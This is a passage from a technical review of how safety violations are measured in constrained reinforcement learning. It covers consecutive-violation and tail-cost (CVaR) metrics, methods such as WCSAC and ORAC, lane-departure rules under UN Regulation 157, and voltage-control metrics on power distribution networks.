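None of the measures in the previous table depends on whether the unsafe steps are consecutive, though ten in a row may be worse than ten scattered ones. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) argues that, during training, long violations are more harmful than a few brief ones. Brief crossings also teach the agent where the boundary lies, while long stays on the unsafe side teach it little. In the paper's illustration, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest run of unsafe steps is 8 in one and 3 in the other.

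Their metric, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), takes three calculations:

1. For each training episode, find the longest run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. For each batch of episodes that the program collects before it updates the policy, keep the largest of these values.
3. Average the results over the batches.

In practice, they do this separately for each third of training and average only the highest values, for example the top tenth.

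Averaging only the highest values can distinguish policies that have the same plain average. The first calculation gives 0.05 (10/200) in every episode for policy A. For policy B, it gives 0.5 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the others. With one episode per batch, the plain average is 0.05 for both policies, but the average of the top tenth is 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B.

Eckel and colleagues tested EMCC on a small task called Circle2D, in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden disc. Episodes last 50 steps and the budget is 5. At the hardest level, WCSAC, which limits the tail of the cost distribution, and CPO both had a cost rate of 0.11 over training. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so in the worst batches CPO's longest violations lasted about 10 steps and WCSAC's about 25.

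CPO was judged to have explored more safely than WCSAC, but its mean cost after training was 8.28, well over the budget, compared with 0.01 for WCSAC.

A policy that ignores the limit can also have a low EMCC. On the same task, the Lagrangian version of TRPO, another standard method, had the lowest EMCC late in training, 0.19. It achieved this by cutting straight through the forbidden disc, and its final policy had a mean cost of 9. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which exposes this case because the cost stays above the budget.

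The metric also depends on batch size. CPO's batches had ten episodes each and WCSAC's had one, and the largest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value. Testing policy B in batches of ten would raise the plain average from 0.05 to about 0.33 with no change in behaviour. CPO's lower value is therefore more convincing, because larger batches tend to raise the metric. A comparison in which the method with larger batches had the higher value would be less convincing.

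Dividing by episode length accounts for episodes that end early. In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, Lagrangian TRPO had a lower mean cost than another method during the first third of training, but largely because its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. But the division also hides how long the unsafe behavior lasted. Ten unsafe steps in a 20-step drive and 100 in a 200-step drive both give 0.5, although the first unsafe period lasts half a second and the second lasts five seconds.

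A single step can also matter on its own, if it goes far enough past the limit. To measure this, the cost has to be graded. In *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a safety function of the state, g(x), and require it to be at most 0 at every moment. For the lane task, a suitable function is

g = |lateral offset| − 1.5 m

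The largest value of g in an episode is a useful summary. A value of −0.4 means the car stayed at least 0.4 m from the limit, and a value of 0.3 means it crossed the limit by up to 0.3 m. The any-violation rate is the share of episodes in which the largest value is above 0, so a paper that reports the distribution of the largest values also gives this rate.

Wang and colleagues build a training objective from the same quantity. Write J for the total task loss, the opposite of return, and z for the loss that a designer is willing to accept. They look for controls that minimise

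max{ largest future g, J − z }

This can be 0 or less only if some controls never break the limit and keep the loss within z. The smallest z for which that is possible is the lowest loss possible without a violation. They use this form because a strict limit otherwise makes a state's value jump, and their neural networks approximate jumps badly.

A graded cost does not help much if a paper reports only its sum. In one CRAX task, a two-legged robot's cost grows with the square of how far its foot enters a hazard. A step one tenth of the way to the centre has a hundredth of the cost of a step onto the centre, so a hundred such steps add up to the same total as one step onto the centre.

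### Violations during training

Each of these measures can describe either the finished policy or the whole training process. The two can differ widely, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes before it can avoid them. Tomilin and colleagues define a *cumulative violation* for training:

cumulative violation = average over training of max(0, C(t) − d) / d

C(t) is the policy's mean total cost per episode after t steps of training. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the budget by 50% on average over training.

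Cumulative violation addresses the weakness that Ray and colleagues conceded. Suppose one training run in the lane task holds the mean cost at exactly 10 and another spends half its time at 0 and half at 20. Both have a cost rate of 5%, but their cumulative violations are 0 and 0.5. However, the metric ignores every cost below the budget, so a run that stays at 10 and one that stays at 0 both have a cumulative violation of 0. A run that produced policy B throughout would also have a cumulative violation of 0, because the formula averages over episodes before it subtracts the budget.

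The two metrics also differ in what they count. Ray and colleagues want a training measure to include everything the agent did, and warn against relying only on separate test episodes. Tomilin and colleagues calculate theirs from evaluated costs at points along the training curve. Such a curve would understate the damage if an agent took extra risks while exploring but not in evaluation.

Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on the easiest level of all eight tasks, with ten training runs of 500 million steps for each. They measured learning speed by the area under the reward curve, relative to the best final reward on the task. P3O, a method that raises its penalty on cost when the policy breaks the constraint, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks and had the highest average speed. The fourth method, FOCOPS, was the fastest on three tasks.

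P3O also had or tied for the highest cumulative violation on every task except one. The ties were on two tasks where no method ever exceeded the budget, so all four had zero violation. Even PPO without any constraint ended within the budget on those two, so the limit had little effect. On the task in which a humanoid robot must run below a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the whole budget.

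On the same task, all four methods satisfied the constraint at the end of training, but three of them had exceeded it earlier, which a table of final results would not show. The exception was FOCOPS, which barely learned the task. Its robot hardly moved, so it easily stayed within the speed limit.

OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, gives the opposite picture of P3O, describing it as "relatively conservative", with slightly lower rewards than PPO-Lagrangian and a smaller share of its training costs above the limit. The OmniSafe and CRAX results come from different tasks and from runs of very different lengths (10 million steps for OmniSafe and 500 million for CRAX). They also use different measures, which matters because a method can exceed the budget rarely but by a wide margin.

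OmniSafe's plots also leave out all data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is questionable for safety data. A car that spends 100 steps outside the lane in one drive out of twenty, and never leaves it in the others, has a mean cost of 5 per drive and a standard deviation of about 22. The bad drives therefore lie more than four standard deviations above the mean. If the filter were applied to single drives, it would delete every violation and the car would appear completely safe.

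### Matching the measure to the harm

The right measure depends on how unsafe steps cause harm. Suppose each step outside the lane has a fixed chance q of causing a collision, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one collision in a drive is then 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ for policy A and 0.1 × [1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰] for policy B.

| Chance of a collision per unsafe step | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
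| 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

At the top of the table, the two policies are equally dangerous, consistent with their equal unsafe-step rates. At the bottom, the risk equals the any-violation rate, which is ten times lower for B.

The unsafe-step rate suits small harms that add up, such as the wear on a machine part with every second of overload. The any-violation rate is better when a single step outside the limit can destroy equipment or injure someone.

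The longest unsafe stretch is the measure to compare when harm takes time to develop. For example, if damage occurs only after two seconds (40 consecutive steps) outside the limit, A never causes any and B causes it in one drive out of ten. The largest single-step cost is appropriate when harm depends on how far the system goes past the limit, provided the cost is graded. The over-budget rate is appropriate when there is a real allowance per episode, such as a permitted number of minutes per day, and the mean excess is appropriate when each minute beyond that allowance incurs a charge.

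When learning takes place on real equipment, violations during training matter, and the total number of unsafe steps is more relevant than the rate. In the lane task, a method that needs 1,000 training drives at a cost rate of 5% causes 10,000 unsafe steps, while one that needs 3,000 drives at 2% causes 12,000.

Violations during training in a simulator harm nobody. P3O's overshoot on the humanoid task would be acceptable there in exchange for faster learning, because its final policy met the constraint. The same overshoot on a physical robot could break the machine long before training ended.

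## Average cost and the cost of the worst episodes

A policy can meet a limit on mean cost and still concentrate its cost in a few very bad episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. The *tail cost*, here the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, is 100.

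### Conditional value at risk

The statistical name for tail cost is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). For an episode with total cost C, and for the worst share α of episodes, the definition is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

F⁻¹(u) is the quantile function, the lowest cost that at least a share u of episodes do not exceed. The integral averages the quantiles in the top share α. With α = 1 the result is the mean cost, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the highest possible cost. To estimate it for α = 0.1 from 100 test episodes, sort the costs from lowest to highest and average the last ten:

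estimated tail cost = (C₍₉₁₎ + C₍₉₂₎ + … + C₍₁₀₀₎) / 10

Policies A and B from the previous section both have a mean cost of 10, but their tail costs are 10 and 100.

A common shortcut is to compute CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the quantile, E[C | C ≥ F⁻¹(1 − α)]. This is correct for continuous distributions, but Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) warn in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that it fails when many outcomes have the same value. In the example above, the 90% quantile is 0, so every episode's cost is at or above it, and the shortcut averages over all episodes and gives 10 instead of 100.

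Replacing "at or above" with "above" fixes this case but not others. If five episodes cost 100 and the rest cost 0, the worst ten include five at 0, so the tail cost is 50. The shortcut gives 5 with "at or above" and 100 with "above". Ties are normal when cost counts unsafe steps, because many episodes have a cost of exactly 0. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers such distributions because models often rely on finite samples.

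The tail cost, here the average over the costliest tenth of episodes, is at most ten times the mean cost, because costs can't be negative and so the costliest tenth can't total more than all the episodes together. If the tail cost of 100 episodes is within budget, at least 91 of those episodes are too, because the ten costliest can't all exceed the budget if their average doesn't, and the other 90 cost no more than any of those ten. Having 91 episodes within budget doesn't guarantee that the tail cost is, since a few very high-cost episodes can push it over.

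### Standard methods on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy *tail-safe* if its tail cost, with α = 0.1, is within the budget. They tested policies from five standard methods on three navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In PointGoal1, a simulated robot drives to a goal past static hazards, and PointGoal2 is a harder version. In PointButton1, the robot must press the correct button while avoiding obstacles, some of which move. The budget is 25, and after training, each policy ran for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

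| Task | Method | Mean cost | Tail cost | Tail cost / budget | Return | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
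| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |

No combination was tail-safe. The tail costs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

However, eight of the nine combinations also exceeded the budget on average, so readers could have spotted those violations from mean cost alone. Only CPO on PointGoal1 fits the paper's title, because its mean cost of 19 was within the budget but its tail cost was 139. Its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods, so it barely did the task. The table also covers only nine of the fifteen possible combinations, and only PointGoal1 has results for all five methods.

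Tetteh and Fleming also tested OQ-SAC, a method they adapted from earlier work, in a later experiment on PointPush1, where the robot pushes an object to a goal. Its mean cost was 20 and its tail cost was 204. They give the ratio of tail cost to mean cost as 10.2, which is above the possible maximum of 10 and must come from dividing rounded numbers. The true ratio is close to 10, so almost all of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. The return was again near zero.

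### Tightening the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then examined whether stricter training could bring the tail within budget on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They had an archive of 38 training runs, each with a different configuration and a single random seed, from four families of methods:

- *Feasibility gating* (13 runs) trains a network to predict whether a violation lies ahead. In some versions, the policy pursues reward only where the prediction is favourable and otherwise tries to get back to safety.
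- *Budget as state* (4 runs) tells the policy what fraction of its cost budget remains, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out.
- *Tail-driven Lagrangian* (12 runs) adjusts the penalty on cost according to the costliest recent training episodes or a similar measure, instead of the mean.
- *Per-state tail estimate* (9 runs) predicts the distribution of future cost for each state and action, and penalises its upper end.

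All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, but the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, the return stayed near zero and the tail cost stayed between 200 and 420. Only 17 configurations on PointGoal1, one of them without any constraint, had the standard 100-episode test. The evidence from the other runs comes from training logs, some of which recorded only mean cost.

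A robot can earn almost no reward and still have a high cost. One possible reason is that a robot that has stopped pursuing the goal can come to rest inside a hazard and incur a cost at every remaining step. Tetteh and Fleming's cost curves for individual episodes are consistent with this, since the worst navigation episodes accumulate cost over long periods.

### Why locomotion was different

The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots run or walk and incur a cost of 1 at each step above a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and in four of five on Walker2d, where the other run had a tail cost of 28.3. On four navigation tasks, OQ-SAC and the two standard methods tested alongside it were never tail-safe, with tail costs ranging from 76 to 475.

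Methods that constrain mean cost also produced tail-safe policies on locomotion tasks. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only mean cost, was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah its mean cost was 308, but lowering its training budget from 25 to 10 gave a tail-safe policy in a single run, with a return of 1,693 against OQ-SAC's 2,868. On Hopper, a version of OQ-SAC that penalised predicted mean cost instead of tail cost was also tail-safe in every run, with a return of 1,246 against the full method's 877.

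Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. In a separate test of 200 episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, and the median return of these safe episodes was above 2,900. On PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

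This explanation is partly true by arithmetic. A tail-safe policy must be within budget in at least 91 of 100 episodes, so if its mean return is high, most of its safe episodes will usually have a high return too. It is still unclear why safe episodes with high return are common in locomotion and rare in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that in navigation, hazards may lie in places the robot has to cross to do its task. A running robot, by contrast, can stay safe by slowing down slightly.

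They tested this by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run at each setting:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Tail cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

Apart from the run with two hazards, the tail cost rises with the number of hazards, as the explanation predicts. That run had the highest share of safe episodes but still had a tail cost of 116, so its six over-budget episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177.

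No setting was tail-safe, even with a single hazard. But every setting used the same penalty on cost, so the test doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have achieved tail safety with one hazard, where 90% of episodes were already within budget.

The comparison between task types has other weaknesses, most of which Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge. Most results come from three training runs, and each tail cost is computed from only ten episodes, which makes it much less precise than a mean over all 100. On every locomotion task, at least one method controlled the tail, while no method did on any navigation task, so the cause could be the layout of the hazards, the way costs accumulate, or some other difference between the two groups.

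### Training on tail cost: WCSAC and ORAC

Some methods limit tail cost during training. WCSAC, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends SAC-Lagrangian. Its *safety critic*, the part that predicts future cost, estimates both the mean Q and the variance V of the cost still to come from each state and action. If that cost follows a normal distribution, its tail cost is

Q + k√V, where k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

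φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the worst tenth k is about 1.75, and for the worst half about 0.80. The method penalises this estimate instead of Q and raises the penalty when the estimate is over budget.

Yang and colleagues tested it on a navigation task with fixed hazards and a budget of 15. They ran 300 test episodes per method, 100 for each of three training runs.

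| Method | Return | Mean cost | Worst half | Worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC (no limit on cost) | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the mean budget, but its tail cost was two and a half times that of SAC, which is trained without using cost. This is a clearer example than CPO on PointGoal1 of a policy that is safe only on average. WCSAC with α = 0.1 was the only method to bring the worst tenth of episodes within budget, and it had the lowest return in the table.

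The 141.8 may come largely from one bad training run, because Yang and colleagues pooled all 300 episodes before they selected the worst 30. Suppose one run produces a policy that costs 100 in 30 of its 100 episodes, and the other two runs produce policies that never incur a cost. The pooled tail cost is 100. Tetteh and Fleming calculate the tail cost for each run and then average the results, which would give 33.

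A cautious agent trained with WCSAC may explore too little to find a good safe policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with ORAC, a method that trains several critics and treats disagreement between them as a sign that an action needs more exploration. While collecting data, ORAC favours actions that, given this disagreement, might have a high return and a low tail cost.

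One experiment shows how a policy can stay within budget on average but exceed it in the worst episodes. It uses a maze with two routes to the goal and a cost budget of 5. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 2 normally and 20 when a guard is present. If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route costs 4.7 on average, but 20 in the worst 5% of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian always learned the short route. Over ten training runs, WCSAC learned the long route in 60% and ORAC in 100%. When the guard appeared in 10% of episodes, these rates fell to 30% and 80%, and the remaining WCSAC runs took neither route.

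McCarthy and colleagues also tested PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with episodes of 400 steps and a cost budget of 10. On PointGoal1, ORAC trained on the worst quarter of episodes had a tail cost of 10.0 for that quarter, equal to the budget. Its return was 32.8, compared with 35.1 for SAC-Lagrangian. On PointButton1, ORAC's tail cost was 12.7, which is 2.7 over budget.

These results conflict with the idea that the tail can't be controlled in navigation. They cover the worst quarter of episodes, which means the worst tenth can cost at most 2.5 times as much per episode. On PointGoal1 that limit is 25, or 2.5 times the budget, while the standard methods Tetteh and Fleming tested reached at least 4.4 times their budget. The two studies differ in episode length, simulation time step and budget, and McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps, five times as long as the main runs of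 OQ-SAC. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

### Why the training estimate differs from the test result

WCSAC and ORAC estimate a different tail cost in training from the one reported in test results. The safety critic predicts the discounted cost from the current state onwards, usually with γ = 0.99, whereas a test adds up the costs of a complete episode with equal weight. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the WCSAC paper, first defines cost without discounting, then adds a discount to make long tasks tractable. With the discount, one prediction can serve for every time step.

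As in the lane task, discounting shrinks late costs, and the effect is larger in longer episodes. Measured from the start of the episode, 100 consecutive steps in a hazard have a discounted cost of 63 if the robot enters the hazard immediately, but only 0.4 if it enters after 500 steps. The critic's estimates for states shortly before the late violation do reflect it, but they exclude costs from earlier in the episode.

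The budget d also needs converting, and the journal version replaces it with a discounted approximation. A cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted value of about 2.5. But 25 unsafe steps in a row at the start have a discounted cost of 22, nearly nine times as much, although both episodes are exactly on budget in a test. ORAC's maze experiment largely avoids this problem because it uses γ = 0.9999 and episodes of at most 100 steps.

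Randomness between episodes can also make the tail cost used in training differ from the tail cost in a test. Suppose one layout in ten is dangerous and costs 100, the other nine cost nothing, and the critic can recognise the layout at the first step. The cost of each layout is then certain, so the critic's tail estimate is 100 in the dangerous one and 0 in the others. WCSAC's formal condition requires the estimate to be within budget in every state, but its rule for adjusting the penalty uses an average over states. At the first step that average is 10, so with a budget of 25 the penalty would fall, even though the tail cost in a test is 100.

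The critic's estimate can also be inaccurate. For the policy with 90 episodes at 0 and ten at 100, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the normal formula gives a tail cost of about 63 instead of 100. According to the journal version, the normal approximation may underestimate cost, and an alternative is to learn the quantiles directly. McCarthy and colleagues found that this alternative still exceeded the budget on their navigation tasks. On PointGoal1, the worst half of episodes had a cost of 14.3 against a budget of 10, and calculating the tail differently from learned quantiles reduced this to 9.0. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) discards the lowest predicted cost quantiles during training because such critics generally tend to underestimate cost.

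The two quantities differed widely in Tetteh and Fleming's tests. They trained the normal version of WCSAC with α = 0.1, and on Hopper the measured tail cost averaged 180 against a budget of 25. However, they used a fixed penalty, whereas the original method adjusts it during training, so the estimate may not be the only cause of the failure.

### When a mean budget is the right one

Mean cost is the better measure for harm that adds up across episodes, such as the wear on a machine part mentioned earlier. Suppose the part lasts for thousands of episodes. One policy has a cost of 12 in every episode, and another has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth. With a budget of 25, only the steady policy is tail-safe. But it wears the part out 20% faster, because its mean cost is 12 and the uneven policy's is 10.

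The uneven policy's bad episodes hardly matter over the life of the part, because its total cost over 10,000 independent episodes averages 100,000 with a standard deviation of 3,000, or 3% of the average. Choosing the policy with the lower tail cost would shorten the part's life without protecting anything.

Sarykalin and colleagues list both the mean and CVaR among the *coherent* risk measures, which satisfy a set of consistency conditions. One condition is that a policy that costs at least as much as another in every outcome can't have a lower risk. They also caution that CVaR may perform poorly on new data if the model of the tail is wrong.

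Either measure can suit energy use. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, list limits on energy consumption alongside collision avoidance and balance, and argue for risk-averse constraints in such tasks. This makes sense for a robot whose battery must last a whole trip, because one trip that uses too much energy leaves it stranded. If the robot runs on mains power and the owner pays by the unit, trips that use less energy offset those that use more, and the mean is enough.

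McCarthy and colleagues treat the two kinds of harm separately in a simulated building that has to stay comfortable during random power cuts. The policy optimises average reward, which includes electricity demand, while deviation from the desired temperature is a cost with a limit on the worst 5% of episodes. ORAC's cost in those episodes was 703, within the limit of 720. SAC-Lagrangian's was 861, and its mean cost of 773 was also over the limit, but its average penalty for electricity demand was less than half of ORAC's.

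## How lane departures and voltage excursions are counted

The violation rate for either task depends on the position or voltage at which a violation begins, the time between readings, and the denominator a paper uses. Changing any of these can change the rate several-fold even when the car and the grid behave the same.

### Where a lane departure begins

Amiri describes the 1.5 m limit in the lane task as the lane width. If it is the distance from the lane's centre to either edge, the lane is 3 m wide, and a car whose centre is at the limit has half its body over the line. A car 1.8 m wide first touches the line when its centre is 0.6 m from the lane's centre, and a lorry 2.5 m wide does so at 0.25 m. The lane would have to be 4.8 m wide for the car to first touch the line at 1.5 m.

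A graded alternative is to charge for the share of the body outside the lane:

share outside = (|y| + w/2 − L/2) / w

Here y is the offset of the car's centre, w is the car's width and L is the lane's width. Negative results count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. At an offset of 1 m, 22% of the 1.8 m car is outside the 3 m lane.

To compare the rules, suppose the painted lines are 0.15 m wide and lie just outside the 3 m lane. The car drifts out from the centre at 1 metre per second, reaches a peak offset, and drifts back at the same speed. With readings every 0.05 seconds, two such drifts give these totals:

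| Rule | Offset at which counting starts | Peak at 1.4 m | Peak at 1.6 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tyre on the line | 0.6 m | 31 | 39 |
| Tyre past the outer edge of the line | 0.75 m | 25 | 33 |
| Centre of the car past 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 0 | 3 |
| Share of the body outside, summed over the steps | 0.6 m | 7.1 | 11.1 |

With a budget of 10, both drives pass under the rule for the centre and fail under either tyre rule. Under the rule for the share of the body, only the first passes. The table's figures are calculated as if the car were parallel to the lane, but its nose points towards the line as it leaves, which puts the front tyre a few centimetres further over.

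The centre rule is convenient because the simulator already tracks the offset and no vehicle width is needed. But it gives lower departure rates than a tyre rule would. Amiri reports that, under the strongest attack, the car trained with RADAR was beyond the limit in 4.2% of steps. If the lane is 3 m wide, a tyre was over the line in at least 4.2% of steps, and the share could be much higher if the car's offset was often between 0.75 and 1.5 m.

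Amiri also gives an episode rate of 24% for the same car, but in one passage defines it as the share of drives with any violation and in another as the share of drives over budget. A rate of 4.2% is an average of 8.4 unsafe steps per 200-step drive. If 24% of drives contain a violation, those drives average 35 unsafe steps, or 1.75 seconds with at least half the car over the line.

The time between readings has a smaller effect in this task. The drift that peaks at 1.6 m spends 0.2 seconds beyond 1.5 m, so readings every 0.05 seconds always catch it, while readings every 0.5 seconds would miss it 60% of the time. The step length also changes how much time a budget covers, so a budget of 10 steps is 0.5 seconds at 0.05 seconds per step and 1 second at 0.1.

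### What the road standards require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for extended periods without driver input. The regulation entered into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the system must be able to change lanes by itself when it brings the car to a safe stop.

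The regulation requires the system to keep the vehicle inside its lane and not to cross any lane marking unintentionally. It measures a crossing from the outer edge of the front tyre to the outer edge of the marking (the second rule in the table above). The requirement allows no steps or seconds of violation. In the example, the car breaks it at an offset of 0.75 m, half the offset at which Amiri's cost begins.

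Another provision, directly relevant to Amiri's steering attack, requires the system to aim to recover its original safe state of motion after a disturbance that doesn't call for an emergency manoeuvre. A test of that provision would measure how far the car moved and how long it took to return, but a count of steps beyond 1.5 m measures neither.

The word "unintentionally" also matters because the regulation permits a suitably equipped car to cross a marking when it changes lanes, avoids a collision, makes way for an emergency vehicle, or drives around an obstacle that partly blocks the lane. In traffic, a counter that uses only the car's position would wrongly record all of these as violations. This problem doesn't arise in Amiri's task, where the car has no reason to leave its lane and every crossing is a failure.

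The regulation uses other distances for other purposes. When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation measures the time to collision at the moment that vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the marking. A car driving around an obstacle must check the neighbouring lane for traffic if it crosses the marking by more than 1 m. In the example, when the car's centre is 1.5 m out, its tyre is 0.75 m past the marking.

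Driver assistance has a weaker requirement. Under ISO 11270 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2014), lane keeping assistance supports the driver but does not drive automatically or "prevent possible lane departures", and the driver remains responsible throughout. A departure while the system is on is therefore not in itself a system failure. ISO's draft revision describes the purpose as helping drivers prevent departures from the lane or the road edge, which is closer to a safety target. The German standards body DIN dates the start of the revision project to October 2025.

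A learned policy that steers without a driver, as in Amiri's task, is much more like the systems covered by the UN regulation than those covered by the ISO standard. The corresponding measure is the share of drives in which a front tyre crosses the lane marking at least once.

### Buses, steps and the controllable rate

A lane has one car in it, but a grid has many buses, and a paper must decide how to combine them. Let N be the number of buses and n the number of steps, and let x(i, t) be 1 if bus i is out of range at step t and 0 otherwise. Three common measures are:

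- *Out-of-range share* = the sum of x(i, t) over all buses and steps, divided by N × n
- *Any-bus rate* = the share of steps at which x(i, t) = 1 for at least one bus
- *Controllable rate* = 1 − any-bus rate

The controllable rate comes from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Its benchmark, MAPDN, simulates the local networks that deliver electricity to homes and businesses. Rooftop solar panels can push the voltage up at midday, and heavy demand can pull it down in the evening. Each solar inverter, which connects the panels to the grid, acts as a separate learning controller and adjusts its reactive power, the part of the power flow that raises or lowers voltage without delivering net energy. The networks have 33, 141 and 322 buses, the allowed voltage range is 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, and each step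 lasts three minutes.

The any-bus rate is at least as high as the out-of-range share and can be up to N times as high. If 0.1% of all readings in the 322-bus network are out of range, the controllable rate can be anywhere from 67.8%, if each bad reading occurs at a different step, to 99.9%, if all buses are out of range at the same steps.

The two measures reverse rankings in Wang and colleagues' test results. The rows below are from the 322-bus network. Each learned controller's name combines an algorithm with the shape of its penalty on voltage deviations. L1 penalizes absolute deviations, L2 penalizes squared deviations, and BL is a bowl-shaped penalty that is gentle inside the range and steep outside it.

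| Controller | Readings out of range | Too low | Too high | Controllable rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No control | 18.2% | 15.6% | 2.5% | 32.1% |
| Droop control | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| MADDPG-L1 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 77.7% |
| IDDPG-BL | 4.7% | 1.1% | 3.6% | 40.9% |
| SQDDPG-L2 | 9.1% | 0.3% | 8.8% | 44.0% |
| SQDDPG-L1 | 11.7% | 0.3% | 11.4% | 29.6% |

SQDDPG-L1 had far fewer readings out of range than no control, but its controllable rate was lower because it had slightly more bad steps, meaning steps with at least one bus out of range. Dividing the out-of-range share by the any-bus rate gives the average share of buses out of range at a bad step. This was about 27% (86 buses) without control and about 17% (54 buses) with SQDDPG-L1. IDDPG-BL and SQDDPG-L2 also had fewer readings out of range than no control but lower controllable rates, with averages of 26 and 52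 buses out of range at a bad step.

The learned controllers ran for only ten test episodes each, so the 2.5-point gap between SQDDPG-L1 and no control could be chance. But the same kind of reversal also occurs on the 33-bus network, where one controller lowered the out-of-range share from 6.3% to 4.6% but had a controllable rate of 65.4%, against 70.6% for no control.

Neither measure shows whether the voltage was too high or too low. Without control, most out-of-range readings were too low. With SQDDPG-L1, nearly all of them were too high, so the controller had largely replaced undervoltage with overvoltage. An engineer who wants to protect equipment from overvoltage would prefer no control to SQDDPG-L1, whichever of the two overall rates the paper reports.

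Wang and colleagues also report the depth of the excursions, but they seem to measure it differently for learned and conventional controllers. On the 33-bus network, droop control has no readings below 0.95 pu but an average largest drop of 0.025 pu, which makes sense only as a distance from nominal. IDDPG-L1 has 0.7% of readings below 0.95 pu but a largest drop of 0.000 pu, which makes sense only as a distance below the limit. Comparing the two drops directly would make the learned controller look better than it was.

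### The size of the network

A single bus slightly out of range is enough to fail a step, so a grid with one faulty bus and 321 perfect ones can have a controllable rate of 0%. *Stabilizing Voltage in Power Distribution Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Transformer*, a 2022 paper on the same benchmark, calls the controllable rate the most critical metric for this task, but its claim that a low value means the entire grid is in danger doesn't follow.

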